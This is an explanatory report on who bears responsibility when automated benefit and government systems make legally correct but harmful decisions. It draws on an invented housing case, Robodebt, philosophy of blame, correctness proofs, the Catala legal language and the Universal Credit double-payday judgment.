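# Responsibility for harmful but correct decisions by automated government systems

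## The question and the terms it needs

Governments and financial institutions use software to decide who receives a benefit, who qualifies for care, who gets a loan and which trades go through. Philosophers, lawyers and regulators have long asked who is responsible when such software makes a mistake. The problem is harder when the software correctly applies the rule that a legislature or regulator set, and its makers can prove that it does, but the decision still seriously damages somebody's life. It is then unclear who, if anyone, has to answer for the damage, and who has to remedy it.

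In an invented case, a parliament wants to stop paying rent support on empty flats. It passes an Act under which support ends once the claimant has been away from home for more than 28 days in a row, and a new claim pays nothing for its first eight weeks. The housing authority uses a program to apply the rule, and before launch its engineers prove mathematically that the program ends support in exactly the cases the Act describes. A woman who holds both the tenancy and the claim then spends 40 days in hospital while her partner and two children stay in the flat. The program ends the support on day 29. She claims again when she comes home, but the arrears grow while she waits, and the landlord evicts the family. The hospital dates were accurate, the Act contains no exception for patients, and a judge reviewing the file would find that the authority did what the law required.

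### The system and the harm

The housing program is an example of governance AI. In this report, the term means any automated system, from fixed rules to learned models, that makes or settles decisions for a public authority or for an institution with similar power over people, such as a bank. A system settles a decision when an official formally makes it but in practice signs whatever the system produces. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term "AI-enabled" for systems that use machine learning, because these reach their outputs without a full set of instructions and are harder to predict. That definition excludes a benefits program with fixed rules, but governance AI deliberately includes it. Such a program shows the problem more clearly than a learned model would, because nobody can blame the eviction on a machine that behaved unexpectedly.

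A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do. Verification means showing that the system meets its specification, either by mathematical proof or by a certificate that a computer can check. In the housing case, the specification is the rule about 28 days and eight weeks, written in a formal language. The proof covers every possible household record, whereas ordinary testing would cover only a sample. The proof does not show that the specification matches the law or that the law treats people acceptably.

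A decision harms a person when it leaves them worse off than before, or worse off than they were entitled to be. Either can happen without the other. Someone whom an agency wrongly refuses a first payment loses nothing they already had, but has less than the law entitled them to. The evicted family received every payment the Act allowed, but lost their home. Harming someone in this sense does not always wrong them, since even a fair fine harms the person who pays it. Calling the eviction a harm therefore leaves open whether anyone wronged the family.

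### When the system is simply wrong

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was a different kind of failure. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the scheme took a benefit recipient's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher and the person could not show that their report was correct, the agency demanded repayment. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, and claimed benefits only while they had no income. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight and turns their truthful report of no income into an apparent debt. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, found that the method broke the Social Security Act and often produced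 inaccurate results.

The software may well have averaged without error, but the method officials had chosen for it was wrong. Once the government conceded the mistake, the fairly obvious remedy was to stop using the method, cancel the debts and return the money. In June 2026 a court also approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants, which helped bring the scheme's cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The National Anti-Corruption Commission also found misconduct, concluding that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for cabinet, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

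The usual reply, "fix the error", does not work for the housing family because there is no false figure to correct, and an official who restored the support would be breaking the law. Parliament can change the rule, but it would have to decide what the new rule should be, and that rule may not help a family that the old one has already made homeless.

Better procedure does not obviously help either. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to review, that departments explain in plain language how the process works, and that they open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. If the housing authority had done all of this, the reviewer would still have upheld the decision, the explanation would have been accurate, and the experts would have reported that the program follows the Act.

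The Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted those words in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day the report came out. The housing case involves no illegality, so the question is how much of the complaint about fairness still applies.

### Five senses of responsibility

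The question "who is responsible?" combines several questions. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed this with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer quotes in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. Courts held him legally responsible for negligence and for the loss of life, and he was morally responsible for the deaths.

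Hart sorted these uses into role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility, and Porter and colleagues build their scheme on that list. They leave out public law, which governs most of what a benefits agency does. For decisions like the one about the flat, it helps to separate five senses of responsibility.

Causal responsibility is the broadest kind, and even a storm can have it. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. The statute, the program, the hospital stay and the landlord's decision all pass that test for the eviction. A list of causes shows little more than who might be responsible in some further sense.

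Role-responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. The captain had to look after his passengers from the moment he took command, whether or not anything went wrong. A badly defined role can contain duties that conflict, such as an engineer's duties to deliver a product on time and to make sure it is safe. A role can also be too narrow. The housing engineers' task was to match the program to the Act, which they did perfectly, but perhaps nobody had the task of asking what the Act would do to people in hospital.

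Blameworthiness means deserving blame for an outcome because of a fault in what one did, intended or neglected. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a pilot who starts her take-off without knowing that the gust lock, which holds the plane's control surfaces still while it is parked, is on. She is still to blame if her ignorance is her own fault, for example because she skipped the checklist. Much recent philosophy, following P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", connects blame with the attitude behind an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains that people resent an injury done in contemptuous disregard in a way that would be unreasonable if the same injury were an accident. On this view, the family's resentment would be fitting if parliament had known about hospital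 patients and not cared, but much less so if it had tried honestly and carefully to protect them and failed.

Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to those it affects. Trystan Goetze, in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, describes a loan applicant who asks a financial adviser for the reasons behind a decision and, if they seem poor, takes the matter to the adviser's supervisor or to a regulator. An adviser who decided well owes those reasons just as much as one who decided badly, so a person can be answerable without being to blame. (Some philosophers, David Shoemaker among them, use "answerability" differently, for a kind of responsibility that concerns a person's evaluative judgements.)

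A duty of repair is a duty to compensate or restore the person harmed, whether or not one was at fault. Goetze's example is a parent whose child misbehaves and damages something. The parent did not control the child and perhaps could not have foreseen the misbehaviour, and nobody would blame the parent as if they had done it themselves. People still expect the parent to apologise and help put things right. Goetze extends the idea to those who build and deploy computer systems, and adds that even "technically correct outputs might still be harmful", and that someone must still be accountable when they are.

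These responsibilities may fall to different people or institutions. The housing authority might owe the family an explanation and the treasury might owe them money, while nobody deserves blame.

### The conditions for blame

Moral responsibility of the kind that makes blame appropriate has conditions attached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three that most accounts share:

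- There is a causal connection between the person and the outcome, which usually means that the person had some control over events.
- The person knew, or was able to consider, what the action might lead to.
- The person was free to act otherwise.

The list has roots in Aristotle, who held that praise and blame apply to voluntary acts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral responsibility. For an act to be voluntary, it must originate in the agent, without outside compulsion, and the agent must be aware of what he or she is doing. Many writers still work with two conditions, control and knowledge. The three-part list is more useful for government, where a person can clearly contribute to a harm but have no lawful alternative.

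A caseworker at the housing authority, for example, may have taken the family's phone call and known exactly what would happen, but the Act gave her no discretion. How far that excuses her is debatable, since officials can object or resign. The engineers were free to turn the work down, but may have had no idea how the rule would affect patients. If nobody met all three conditions, the case might be what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one is fully responsible, although a person who had done the same thing would have been.

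That leaves the rule-maker, the person or body with authority to set or change the rule that the system applies, which here is parliament. Its causal connection with the eviction is clear, and so is its freedom, because it could have written in an exception for hospital stays. A principle from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio, quoted in the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, fits this position. If an agent is responsible for one thing and that thing causes another, the agent is also responsible for the second, provided the relevant conditions about knowledge hold. Parliament is responsible for the Act, and the Act helped to cause the eviction. The remaining question is what parliament knew or should have known.

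### What the rule-maker could foresee

Three versions of the housing case differ only on that point.

1. The rule-maker foresaw the harm. A ministry paper estimated that 300 hospital patients a year would lose their support, and parliament passed the rule anyway.
2. The rule-maker could have foreseen the harm but did not. Nobody mentioned patients in the debate, although published hospital statistics would have shown within an afternoon how many people stay longer than 28 days.
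3. The rule-maker could not have foreseen the harm. Stays of that length were almost unknown when parliament voted, and became common only when a new disease began to keep patients in isolation for six weeks.

Philosophers disagree about how many of these leave room for blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the main positions. On foresight views, which Michael Zimmerman and others defend, people are responsible only for consequences they actually foresaw, so parliament is not responsible unless it had something like the ministry paper. Foreseeability views add consequences that a person could reasonably have foreseen. This seems intuitive, since a teacher who does not prepare for class and then misleads the students seems to be at fault even if the teacher never thought of the risk. A few philosophers require neither foresight nor foreseeability, which could make parliament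 responsible even for the effects of the new disease. That seems too strong, at least if causing a preventable outcome is enough for responsibility. Suppose that a pilot skips a checklist, which leads to a crash that bankrupts the airline. The pilot would then be responsible for the bankruptcy too, despite having good reason to think that the company was financially sound.

The case of the missing statistics is awkward because, as Daniel Miller argued in 2017, a person can be blameless for failing to foresee something foreseeable. If blameless ignorance excuses people's actions, it should also excuse the consequences, so showing that they could have foreseen those consequences is not enough to blame them. Their failure to look must also have been a fault. A parliament with a research service and a year to consider the bill would find that hard to deny, but one that legislated overnight in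 an emergency might have a decent excuse.

No parliament foresees the harm a rule will do to a particular family. If responsibility required that, no one who makes general rules would ever be responsible for what the rules do to individuals. So for rule-makers it has to be enough to foresee the type of harm, as several philosophers hold on other grounds. But the type cannot be too broad, since every legislator knows that almost any rule will hurt somebody. "Tenants will lose their support while they are in hospital" seems about specific enough, though the literature has no agreed way of deciding how specific the type must be.

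Foresight also changes with time. In the version with the new disease, parliament could not have foreseen the first evictions. If it keeps the rule after newspapers report them, it foresees the next evictions as clearly as if a ministry paper had predicted them, even though the Act, the program and the proof are unchanged.

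## What a proof of correctness shows and what it leaves open

The housing authority's engineers have a proof that their program applies the 28-day rule as specified. When the evicted family complains, the weight this proof should carry depends on exactly what it proves. A proof for a three-line program is short enough to follow in full.

### Proving a small program correct

A correctness proof relates a program to a precondition, which describes the inputs the program has to handle, and a postcondition, which describes what must be true of its output. Computer scientists write this as {P} C {Q}, where P is the precondition, C the program and Q the postcondition, and call it a Hoare triple, after Tony Hoare. It means that whenever P holds and C finishes running, Q holds afterwards. The proof has to cover every input that P permits.

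Suppose that the housing Act also caps support at 900 a month. The program could then look like this:

```
if days_away > 28 then support := 0
else if rent > 900 then support := 900
else support := rent
```

The precondition is that `days_away` and `rent` are numbers no smaller than zero. The postcondition is that support equals 0 if the tenant has been away for more than 28 days, and otherwise equals the rent or 900, whichever is smaller. The proof goes through the possible cases:

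- If the tenant has been away for more than 28 days, the first line sets support to 0, as the postcondition requires.
- If the tenant has been away for 28 days or fewer and the rent is above 900, the second line sets support to 900, which is the smaller figure.
- If the tenant has been away for 28 days or fewer and the rent is 900 or less, the third line sets support to the rent, which is no larger than 900.

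Every permitted input falls into exactly one of these cases, so the proof is complete. Testing every absence of up to a year against every rent of up to 3,000, to the cent, would take about 110 million runs and would still not cover longer absences or higher rents.

For larger programs, engineers use tools called SMT solvers, which search for an input that breaks the postcondition. If an engineer had typed "28 or more" in the first line by mistake, the solver would return the case of a tenant who has been away for exactly 28 days and loses support too early. But if the engineer had misread the Act and typed "28 or more" into the postcondition as well, the solver would find no such case, and the proof would succeed even though the tenant would still lose support too early.

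Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, describes a programmer who wants to split a number C into two factors and specifies that the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the finished program returns 1 and 14. It returns 1 and the number itself for every input, and this always meets the specification because the programmer forgot to rule out 1. Smith thought that computer scientists should speak of "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", since the proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree. When they disagree, there is no more reason to trust the specification than the program.

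So a decision can be correct at several levels. Program correctness means that the output is what the specification requires. Legal correctness means that the decision is what the law requires on the facts. A decision is morally acceptable if it wrongs no one, all things considered. The proof establishes only program correctness, so the decision can still be unlawful or morally unacceptable. A program can also fail verification and still treat the tenant lawfully, for example if the specification wrongly has "28 or more" and a careless programmer types "more than 28".

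### Turning a statute into code

Real statutes are easy to misread because the exceptions to a rule may be pages away from it. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language designed around this problem. The language is meant for tax, family benefits, pensions and other areas where the law more or less describes a calculation and leaves little to judgement. A programmer and a lawyer work through the statute together and write the code for each paragraph directly beneath it.

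The main example for Catala, a programming language for law, is a section of the US tax code about selling one's home. Sellers pay no income tax on the gain if they owned and lived in the home for at least two of the previous five years. A later paragraph limits the exemption to $250,000, another raises the limit to $500,000 for certain married couples, and a third removes the exemption for anyone who has used it within the past two years. In most programming languages, the programmer has to put the special cases first. Catala lets the programmer state the general rule and then add the exceptions in the order of the statute.

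Internally, such a rule becomes a default expression, ⟨e₁, …, eₙ | c :- v⟩. Here e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions, c is the condition for the general rule, and v is the value that the general rule gives. Suppose parliament amends the housing Act so that tenants in hospital may be away for 364 days and tenants in custody awaiting trial for 182, while all other tenants keep the limit of 28. The expression has four possible outcomes:

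| Exceptions that apply | Condition | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | Makes no difference | The value of that exception | A tenant in hospital: 364 days |
| Two or more | Makes no difference | A conflict error, and the program stops | A tenant awaiting trial in a prison hospital |
| None | True | The general value | A tenant on a long holiday: 28 days |
| None | False | Empty: this rule gives no value | A person who is not a tenant |

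A conflict means that either the programmer has made a mistake or the law is flawed, and a legislature would want to know about it before anyone makes a claim. The original Act would not have produced a conflict, because it applied the general value of 28 days to the woman in hospital, just as it would to a tenant on holiday. The logic is the same whether parliament forgot an exception or considered and rejected it.

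Catala's compiler, the program that translates Catala into code a computer can run, could also introduce errors. Merigoux and colleagues therefore verified the step they considered most delicate, in which default expressions become ordinary functions. They used F*, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof). While working on the proof, they found that the theorem they first wanted was false for their design, so they proved a variant. It implies that if a default expression evaluates to some value, its translation evaluates to the translation of that value. The work took about 3,500 lines and one person-month.

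The proof covers only one of the compiler's steps and leaves out some features of the language. The working compiler runs a separate version of that step, about 100 lines long, instead of the verified code. The developers compared the two versions by reading them side by side.

Catala's practical success came from translating the law into code. The team coded the whole French family benefits calculation from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. Their test cases gave the same results as the government's online simulator. They then read the simulator's source code, OpenFisca, and found that it had missed an exemption from the income cap for families with one child in overseas territories. OpenFisca's developers fixed the bug after the team reported it. The team had found it by going through the law article by article, as the method requires, and then comparing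 the two programs, not by proving a theorem.

### Letting a language model translate the law

Translating statutes by hand is slow. The Catala team needed four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers to translate about 15% of the section on home sales. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose having a language model do the translation and a small, fixed program check the result.

In their design, the model translates statutes and precedents into an extended version of Catala, which can also express obligations, permissions and calculations with dates. The checker, which they call the kernel, then looks for inputs with no defined result, for conflicts between rules, and for violations of stated constraints, such as that nobody can owe negative tax. If a check fails, the model receives the error and tries again. If everything passes, the model writes an explanation based on the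 kernel's record of each step. The result is fixed by then, so a bad explanation cannot change it.

The design's guarantee depends on the kind of law. For rules that amount to a calculation, the kernel certifies that the result follows from the formalised rules. Heydari and Leowald use German deadlines as an example. Suppose a letter arrives on Saturday 31 January 2026 and the recipient has one month to act. February has no 31st, so the period ends on the 28th, the last day of the month. That is also a Saturday, so the deadline moves to Monday 2 March. Lawyers make mistakes in such calculations, so a program that provably never does would be valuable.

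Other rules have what legal philosophers call open texture. H. L. A. Hart's example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but bicycles, toy cars and a tank on a war memorial fall in a "penumbra of doubt". For questions like these, the kernel can guarantee only the structure of the analysis. Under the US Constitution, for instance, whether Congress may regulate an activity because of its effect on interstate commerce can depend on five factors, including whether the activity is economic. The kernel can ensure that the analysis covers all five factors in the right order and that the conclusion follows from the answers, but the language model supplies those answers, and they may be wrong.

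Heydari and Leowald expect the penumbra to shrink, because each decided case settles the matter for similar ones. That seems right for courts, but in a benefits agency the software may settle such questions long before a judge sees them. Even the 28-day rule, which looks like pure arithmetic, leaves open whether a patient who spends one night at home in the third week still counts as away for 28 days "in a row". Whoever wrote the code that counts `days_away` had to pick an answer, and the proof assumes it.

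The larger problem is what they call the "specification gap", the difference between the law and its formal version. They concede that if the model encodes the wrong rule, the kernel will verify a wrong conclusion. For example, a program that ended housing support after 18 days instead of 28 would pass a check that support is never negative. They suggest testing the code against worked examples from legal commentaries, generating many more test cases automatically, and having lawyers compare the code with the statute paragraph by paragraph. These steps would help, but somebody still has to know the right answer to each test case.

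The proposal is a design that has not yet been benchmarked. The best evidence it cites for the translation step is that GPT-4.1 produced syntactically valid Catala 88.8% of the time on French tax law, but syntactically valid code can still misstate the law. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on controlling language-model agents and identifies specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. This is weak evidence of how well a current model would translate a housing Act, because planning problems differ from statutes and the review rates the evidence for most of its main findings as very weak. It does show that the share of translations that keep the original meaning can be much lower than the share that compile.

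### Proving that a computation took place

Everything so far assumes that the agency runs the program it verified. A claimant usually cannot check that, and the agency may have reasons to keep the program secret, for example if the program is used to detect fraud.

Cryptography offers a way around this. The agency first publishes a commitment, a short code that binds the agency to one model without revealing it. When the agency later runs the model f on a person's data x and gets the result y, it also produces a proof that y = f(x) for the committed model. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes the basic exchange, in which the person checks the proof against the data and the result and learns nothing about the model's internal parameters. A proof that reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim is called a zero-knowledge proof.

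The computer scientist Joshua Kroll designed a protocol of this sort, called accountable algorithms, for public authorities. The authority commits to its secret rule in advance and records a proof for every decision in a log that nobody can rewrite, so it cannot secretly apply a different rule to people it dislikes. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) describes a flaw in the first version that let anyone falsely accuse the authority of cheating. The repaired version uses digital signatures to prevent that.

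For large models, producing such proofs is still very slow. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that one system took 147.7 seconds to prove an output of 64 tokens (word fragments) that the model had generated in 94.55 milliseconds, about 1,560 times as long. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems while they run, none of the four vendors it examined sells the technology. A faster method relies on special hardware. The processor runs the model in a sealed-off area and signs a record of what it ran, which anyone who trusts the chip's manufacturer can rely on. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes this for public agencies that use language models to help assess grant applications. The record would show that the declared model and scoring rubric had processed the application unaltered. Bicakci adds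 that it would not show that the evaluation was fair or scientifically correct.

A purely cryptographic proof also shows only that y = f(x), which can be true even when f is a terrible rule. If an agency committed to a model that rejects everyone born on a Tuesday, it could give each of them a valid proof that it applied the model correctly.

An agency could try to prove that its model satisfies a measure of fairness, which is more useful to know than that somebody ran the model. *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) describes a system that lets a model's owner do this while keeping the model secret. The proof took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. But someone has to choose the measure, and a model that satisfies it may still treat people unfairly in ways the measure does not capture.

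### The dispute over verification

Computer scientists were arguing about the value of correctness proofs decades before anyone applied them to benefits systems. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, claimed that program verification was bound to fail because it lacks the social process that makes people believe mathematics. Mathematicians find errors by explaining their proofs to colleagues, sending drafts around and reusing each other's theorems, though a faulty proof of the four-colour conjecture still survived for eleven years. The paper argued that nobody would do this with the verification of an ordinary program, because it is enormously long and contains no interesting ideas. It also noted that nobody had even verified a Cobol system that prints real cheques.

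Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who worked on verification, replied in the same journal with a *Letter to the Editor*. In a later note on the letter, he wrote that the critics had made excellent observations but drawn the wrong conclusions. He said they had presented a choice between sensible engineering without verification and a fantasy version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in, though he admitted there were quite a few of those.

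The prediction of failure now looks wrong, because researchers have since verified a working C compiler, CompCert, and an operating-system kernel, seL4. Small programs now check the proofs that De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would read, and mathematicians have begun to rely on these programs too. Heydari and Leowald mention an AI system that solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with computer-checked proofs.

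Two of the 1979 objections have held up much better. The first is that requirements start out informal and programs are formal, so translating one into the other involves an informal step that no formal proof can cover. The second is that comparing a program with its specification is informative only if people derived the two independently, whereas in practice engineers keep adjusting both until they match. The second objection may matter more now that one language model can write the rule, the code and the tests. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that formal checkers are a good remedy for such shared blind spots, since they do not make the model's mistakes in the areas they cover. They still miss errors in the specification.

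De Millo and colleagues also warned of what they called the Titanic effect, in which the more firmly designers believe that a system cannot fail, the worse its failure is. As an example, they cited a programming language whose designers left out the usual provisions for handling errors because they expected users to verify every program. A housing authority might make the same mistake by closing its complaints desk once the proof is finished.

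The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different doubt in 1988. He argued that one can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but only experience can show how a program will behave on a physical machine. Several verification researchers protested that he had misdescribed their aims. There is little to dispute in the argument itself, since a proof about a program does assume that the compiler and the processor work as described. This is probably a minor worry for benefits software, as in the housing case, where the family lost their home even though the program ran on working hardware.

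Smith's objection applies more directly to harmful but correct decisions. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large missile attack from the Soviet Union. The officers on duty doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. The radar had picked up the rising moon. Smith argued that a correctness proof would not have helped, because engineers write both the specification and the program in terms of a model of the world. Any such model has to leave most of the world out, and this one left out the moon. A proof relates the program to the model, but he wrote that there is no theory of how the model relates to the world.

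Verifiers can fairly reply, as Heydari and Leowald do for their own system, that everyone who applies a rule faces the gap between the rule and the world. An agency without a proof has the same gap and may also have bugs and miscalculations. When the housing family complains, the proof lets the reviewer set aside the possibility that the program departed from its specification and look for the problem elsewhere.

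### Where else to look

Smith compares computer systems to a hospital, which can fail at several levels. If the beams collapse, we blame the supplier. If the operating-room door is too narrow for a bed, we blame the architects, and if the hospital is in a forest where no patient can reach it, we blame the planners. A proof of correctness for a government program is a bit like a certificate for the beams. At least four other things have to be right before the person affected gets an acceptable decision.

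The specification has to match the law. Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, who built a tool for testing Catala programs, point out in *CUTECat* (2024) that translating a statute into code is a kind of legal interpretation, which can be mistaken even when lawyers and programmers do it together. A small experiment by the Catala team suggests how easily reviewers miss such mistakes. The team gave 18 law students with no programming experience a short introduction and some code for the tax rule on home sales, with one comparison sign deliberately reversed. In the final round, seven students said they could certify that the code followed the law exactly, but only two of them had spotted the error. The researchers found this encouraging after a two-hour session, and perhaps it is, but an agency would need reviewers who catch such errors much more reliably.

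A proof of correctness does not show that the program's inputs are true. The precondition of the three-line program requires `days_away` to be a number no smaller than zero, but the number need not be accurate. If a clerk enters a stay of 20 days as 40, the program correctly ends the support of someone who is still entitled to it. Robodebt's averaged incomes were also false inputs, though officials had manufactured them by design. Cryptography does not help much, because it can prove that nobody altered the data after it arrived, but the data may already have been wrong.

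A prediction has to be about the right thing and hold for the person concerned. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes an American model that selected patients for extra care, using the cost of their care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because of inequalities in American society, Black patients spend far less on health care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically understated their needs, even though its developers had been worried about bias. A valid proof that it had calculated every score correctly would not have revealed this error. Even a prediction about the right thing can be wrong for the person concerned. Suppose that 80% of tenants with a certain record never come back after a month away, and a model therefore gives the woman in hospital a score of 0.8. That score can be accurate for the group even if she is one of the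 20% who return.

Finally, the rule has to be a good one. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the system meets the need it was built for. Kroll and colleagues warn that even both together can miss dangers, because accidents happen in complex systems even when every component meets its specification. In the housing case, an absence limit, a waiting period for new claims and a landlord's right to evict may each be defensible, but together they left a family homeless because the mother was ill. Nobody specified that outcome, so checking each component separately would not have revealed it.

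An authority could add a requirement to the specification, for instance that no household with children loses its support during a hospital stay, and then prove that the program satisfies it. Someone would have to give the engineers that requirement. Ghanem considers authority over the specification one of the few things that must stay with people, however good the automatic checks become. In the housing case, parliament has that authority. A court can sometimes intervene over a harsh rule, as in 2020, when the English Court of Appeal found it irrational that the government had not changed one. That case concerned Universal Credit and the dates on which people receive their wages.

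## A worked case: Universal Credit and the double payday

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, including those with jobs. A computer calculates each award monthly from the wages that employers report to the tax authority. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) concerned four single mothers who worked and claimed the benefit. The computer had accurate information about their wages and applied the regulations according to the understanding of the Secretary of State, who had made them. Even so, the women's awards varied widely from month to month, and over a year they received hundreds of pounds less than if they had claimed on a different date.

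### How a weekend changed the award

The department calculates Universal Credit over one-month assessment periods, which start on the day of the month when the person first claimed. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, claimed on 31 August 2017, so her periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-to-last day of the next. Her employer paid her on the last working day of each month. In March 2018 the 31st was a Saturday and the 30th was Good Friday, so payday was Thursday 29 March. That fell in the period that began on 28 February, which already included her February wage, so the computer counted two wages in that period and none in the next.

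The award for each period is a maximum amount, which depends on the household's needs, minus a deduction for earnings. Parents and people with limited capability for work also have a work allowance, an amount they can earn before the award starts to fall. For parents who received help with housing costs, it was £192 a month in 2018. The deduction was 63% of any earnings above the allowance:

award = maximum amount − 0.63 × (earnings − work allowance)

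If earnings are below the allowance there is no deduction, and an award cannot fall below zero. In an ordinary month that the department used as an example, Ms Johnson's maximum was £953.85 and she earned £356.97. Her award was 953.85 − 0.63 × (356.97 − 192) = £849.92. With the same wage every month, the formula gives these awards for early 2018:

| Assessment period | Paydays | Earnings counted | Award |
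|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 27 February | 31 January | £356.97 | £849.92 |
| 28 February to 30 March | 28 February and 29 March | £713.94 | £625.03 |
| 31 March to 29 April | None | £0 | £953.85 |
| 30 April to 30 May | 30 April | £356.97 | £849.92 |

The two middle awards add up to £1,578.88, whereas two ordinary awards would be £1,699.84. The difference is £120.96, which is 63% of £192. Two wages in one period share a single allowance, and in the period without a wage there is nothing to set the other allowance against. According to the judgment's calendar for 2018, a person with Ms Johnson's dates lost four allowances that year, which comes to about £484. By 2020 the allowance had risen to £292, so four losses would have cost about £736. (Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, puts the loss at £1,168, but this is the total of the four allowances, and the benefit lost is 63%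 of it.)

Ms Johnson's actual awards varied even more. In the department's examples, she received £386.80 for a period with two wages and £916.08 for a period with none. Her two wages came to £1,029.14, more than in the table, but the formula would still give about £426 for the first period and £953.85 for the second. The judgment does not explain why she received less.

The same arithmetic could favour someone with a higher wage. If a parent with the same maximum award as Ms Johnson earned £1,400 a month, she would ordinarily receive £192.81 each month, or £385.62 over two months. If both wages fell in one period, she would receive nothing for that period and the full £953.85 for the next. When questioned by the independent Social Security Advisory Committee, the department acknowledged that some claimants might gain in this way (*Minutes of the meeting held on 7 October 2020*, 2020).

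### The hardship in evidence

Claire Woods, who worked for a county council, received £913.76 in Universal Credit for a period with one wage, £64.91 for a period with two and £1,281.19 for a period with none. The department paid each award up to a week after the period ended. A household could in principle save the extra wage for the lean month that followed, but it might already have spent the money on rent and food by the time the small award arrived. Ms Woods went further into her overdraft than ever before and had to use food banks.

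Erin Barrett, a hospital healthcare assistant, told the court that none of her awards in nine months had been based on just one wage. She owed about £1,800 in rent, had been to court over unpaid council tax, had borrowed from her parents, brother and friends, and had attempted suicide twice.

The women could do little about it. Ms Woods closed her claim and made a new one, but anyone who reclaimed within six months kept their old dates. Ms Barrett and the fourth claimant, Katie Stewart, asked their employers for a different payday, and the employers refused. The jobcentre had not told any of the four that the date of their claim would matter. Ms Woods's sister, whose assessment periods ran from the 15th to the 14th, did not have the problem.

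Universal Credit was supposed to encourage people to work. Ms Woods turned down a promotion because being paid the higher wage twice in one period would have left her with no benefit for that period. She also put off her plan to become an occupational therapist, since the National Health Service pays its staff on the last working day of the month. Instead, she took a secretarial job at a livestock auction, which agreed to pay her in the first week of the month, and waited tables at a café.

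### A correct reading and an irrational refusal

The legal dispute was about regulation 54, under which a person's earned income "in respect of" an assessment period is "to be based on the actual amounts received in that period". In January 2019 the High Court ruled that the department had misread it. The court held that earnings "based on" the amounts received did not have to equal them, and that the department had to make an adjustment when a period clearly contained another month's wage. On that reading, the computer's awards were legally incorrect because its specification misstated the law.

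In June 2020 the Court of Appeal reversed that part of the ruling. Lady Justice Rose, who wrote the main judgment, concluded "with some reluctance" that a wage counts in the period in which it arrives. She read the words "based on" as allowing only for adjustments listed elsewhere, such as for expenses. A choice about how to build the software helped to settle this reading of the law. Regulation 54 also covers builders who take payment up front and salespeople who receive a bonus for six months' work. If officials had to decide which month each payment belonged to, a computer could no longer do the calculation, and the regulations aimed to make automation possible.

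The same output was an incorrect application of regulation 54 in January 2019 and a correct one in June 2020, although the computation had not changed. A proof that the program counted every wage in the period in which it arrived would have been equally valid on both dates. Lawyers might say that the law had not changed either, since a higher court's ruling normally states what the law has always been, but that would not have helped an engineer who had to write the specification in 2019.

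Rose agreed with the High Court that the result was "odd in the extreme", and the women still won because it was irrational for the minister to leave the regulations without an exception for it. Irrationality is one of several grounds on which English courts review government decisions. A decision is irrational if it is outside the range of reasonable decisions the person could have made. The threshold is very high, especially in social policy, where judges try not to substitute their own preferences for the government's. Courts can review ministers' regulations on this ground, but not Acts of Parliament. The invented housing family could not have used this argument, because their 28-day rule was in the Act itself.

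Rose weighed the disadvantages of leaving the problem alone against those of fixing it, and considered whether a solution would fit the rest of the scheme. The problem affected tens of thousands of people, possibly 85,000, several times a year for as long as they claimed. It discouraged work, and whether it affected someone depended on their payday and the date of their claim. The government's barrister accepted that the effect was arbitrary and that no policy required it. Rose concluded that "no reasonable" Secretary of State would have refused to solve the problem.

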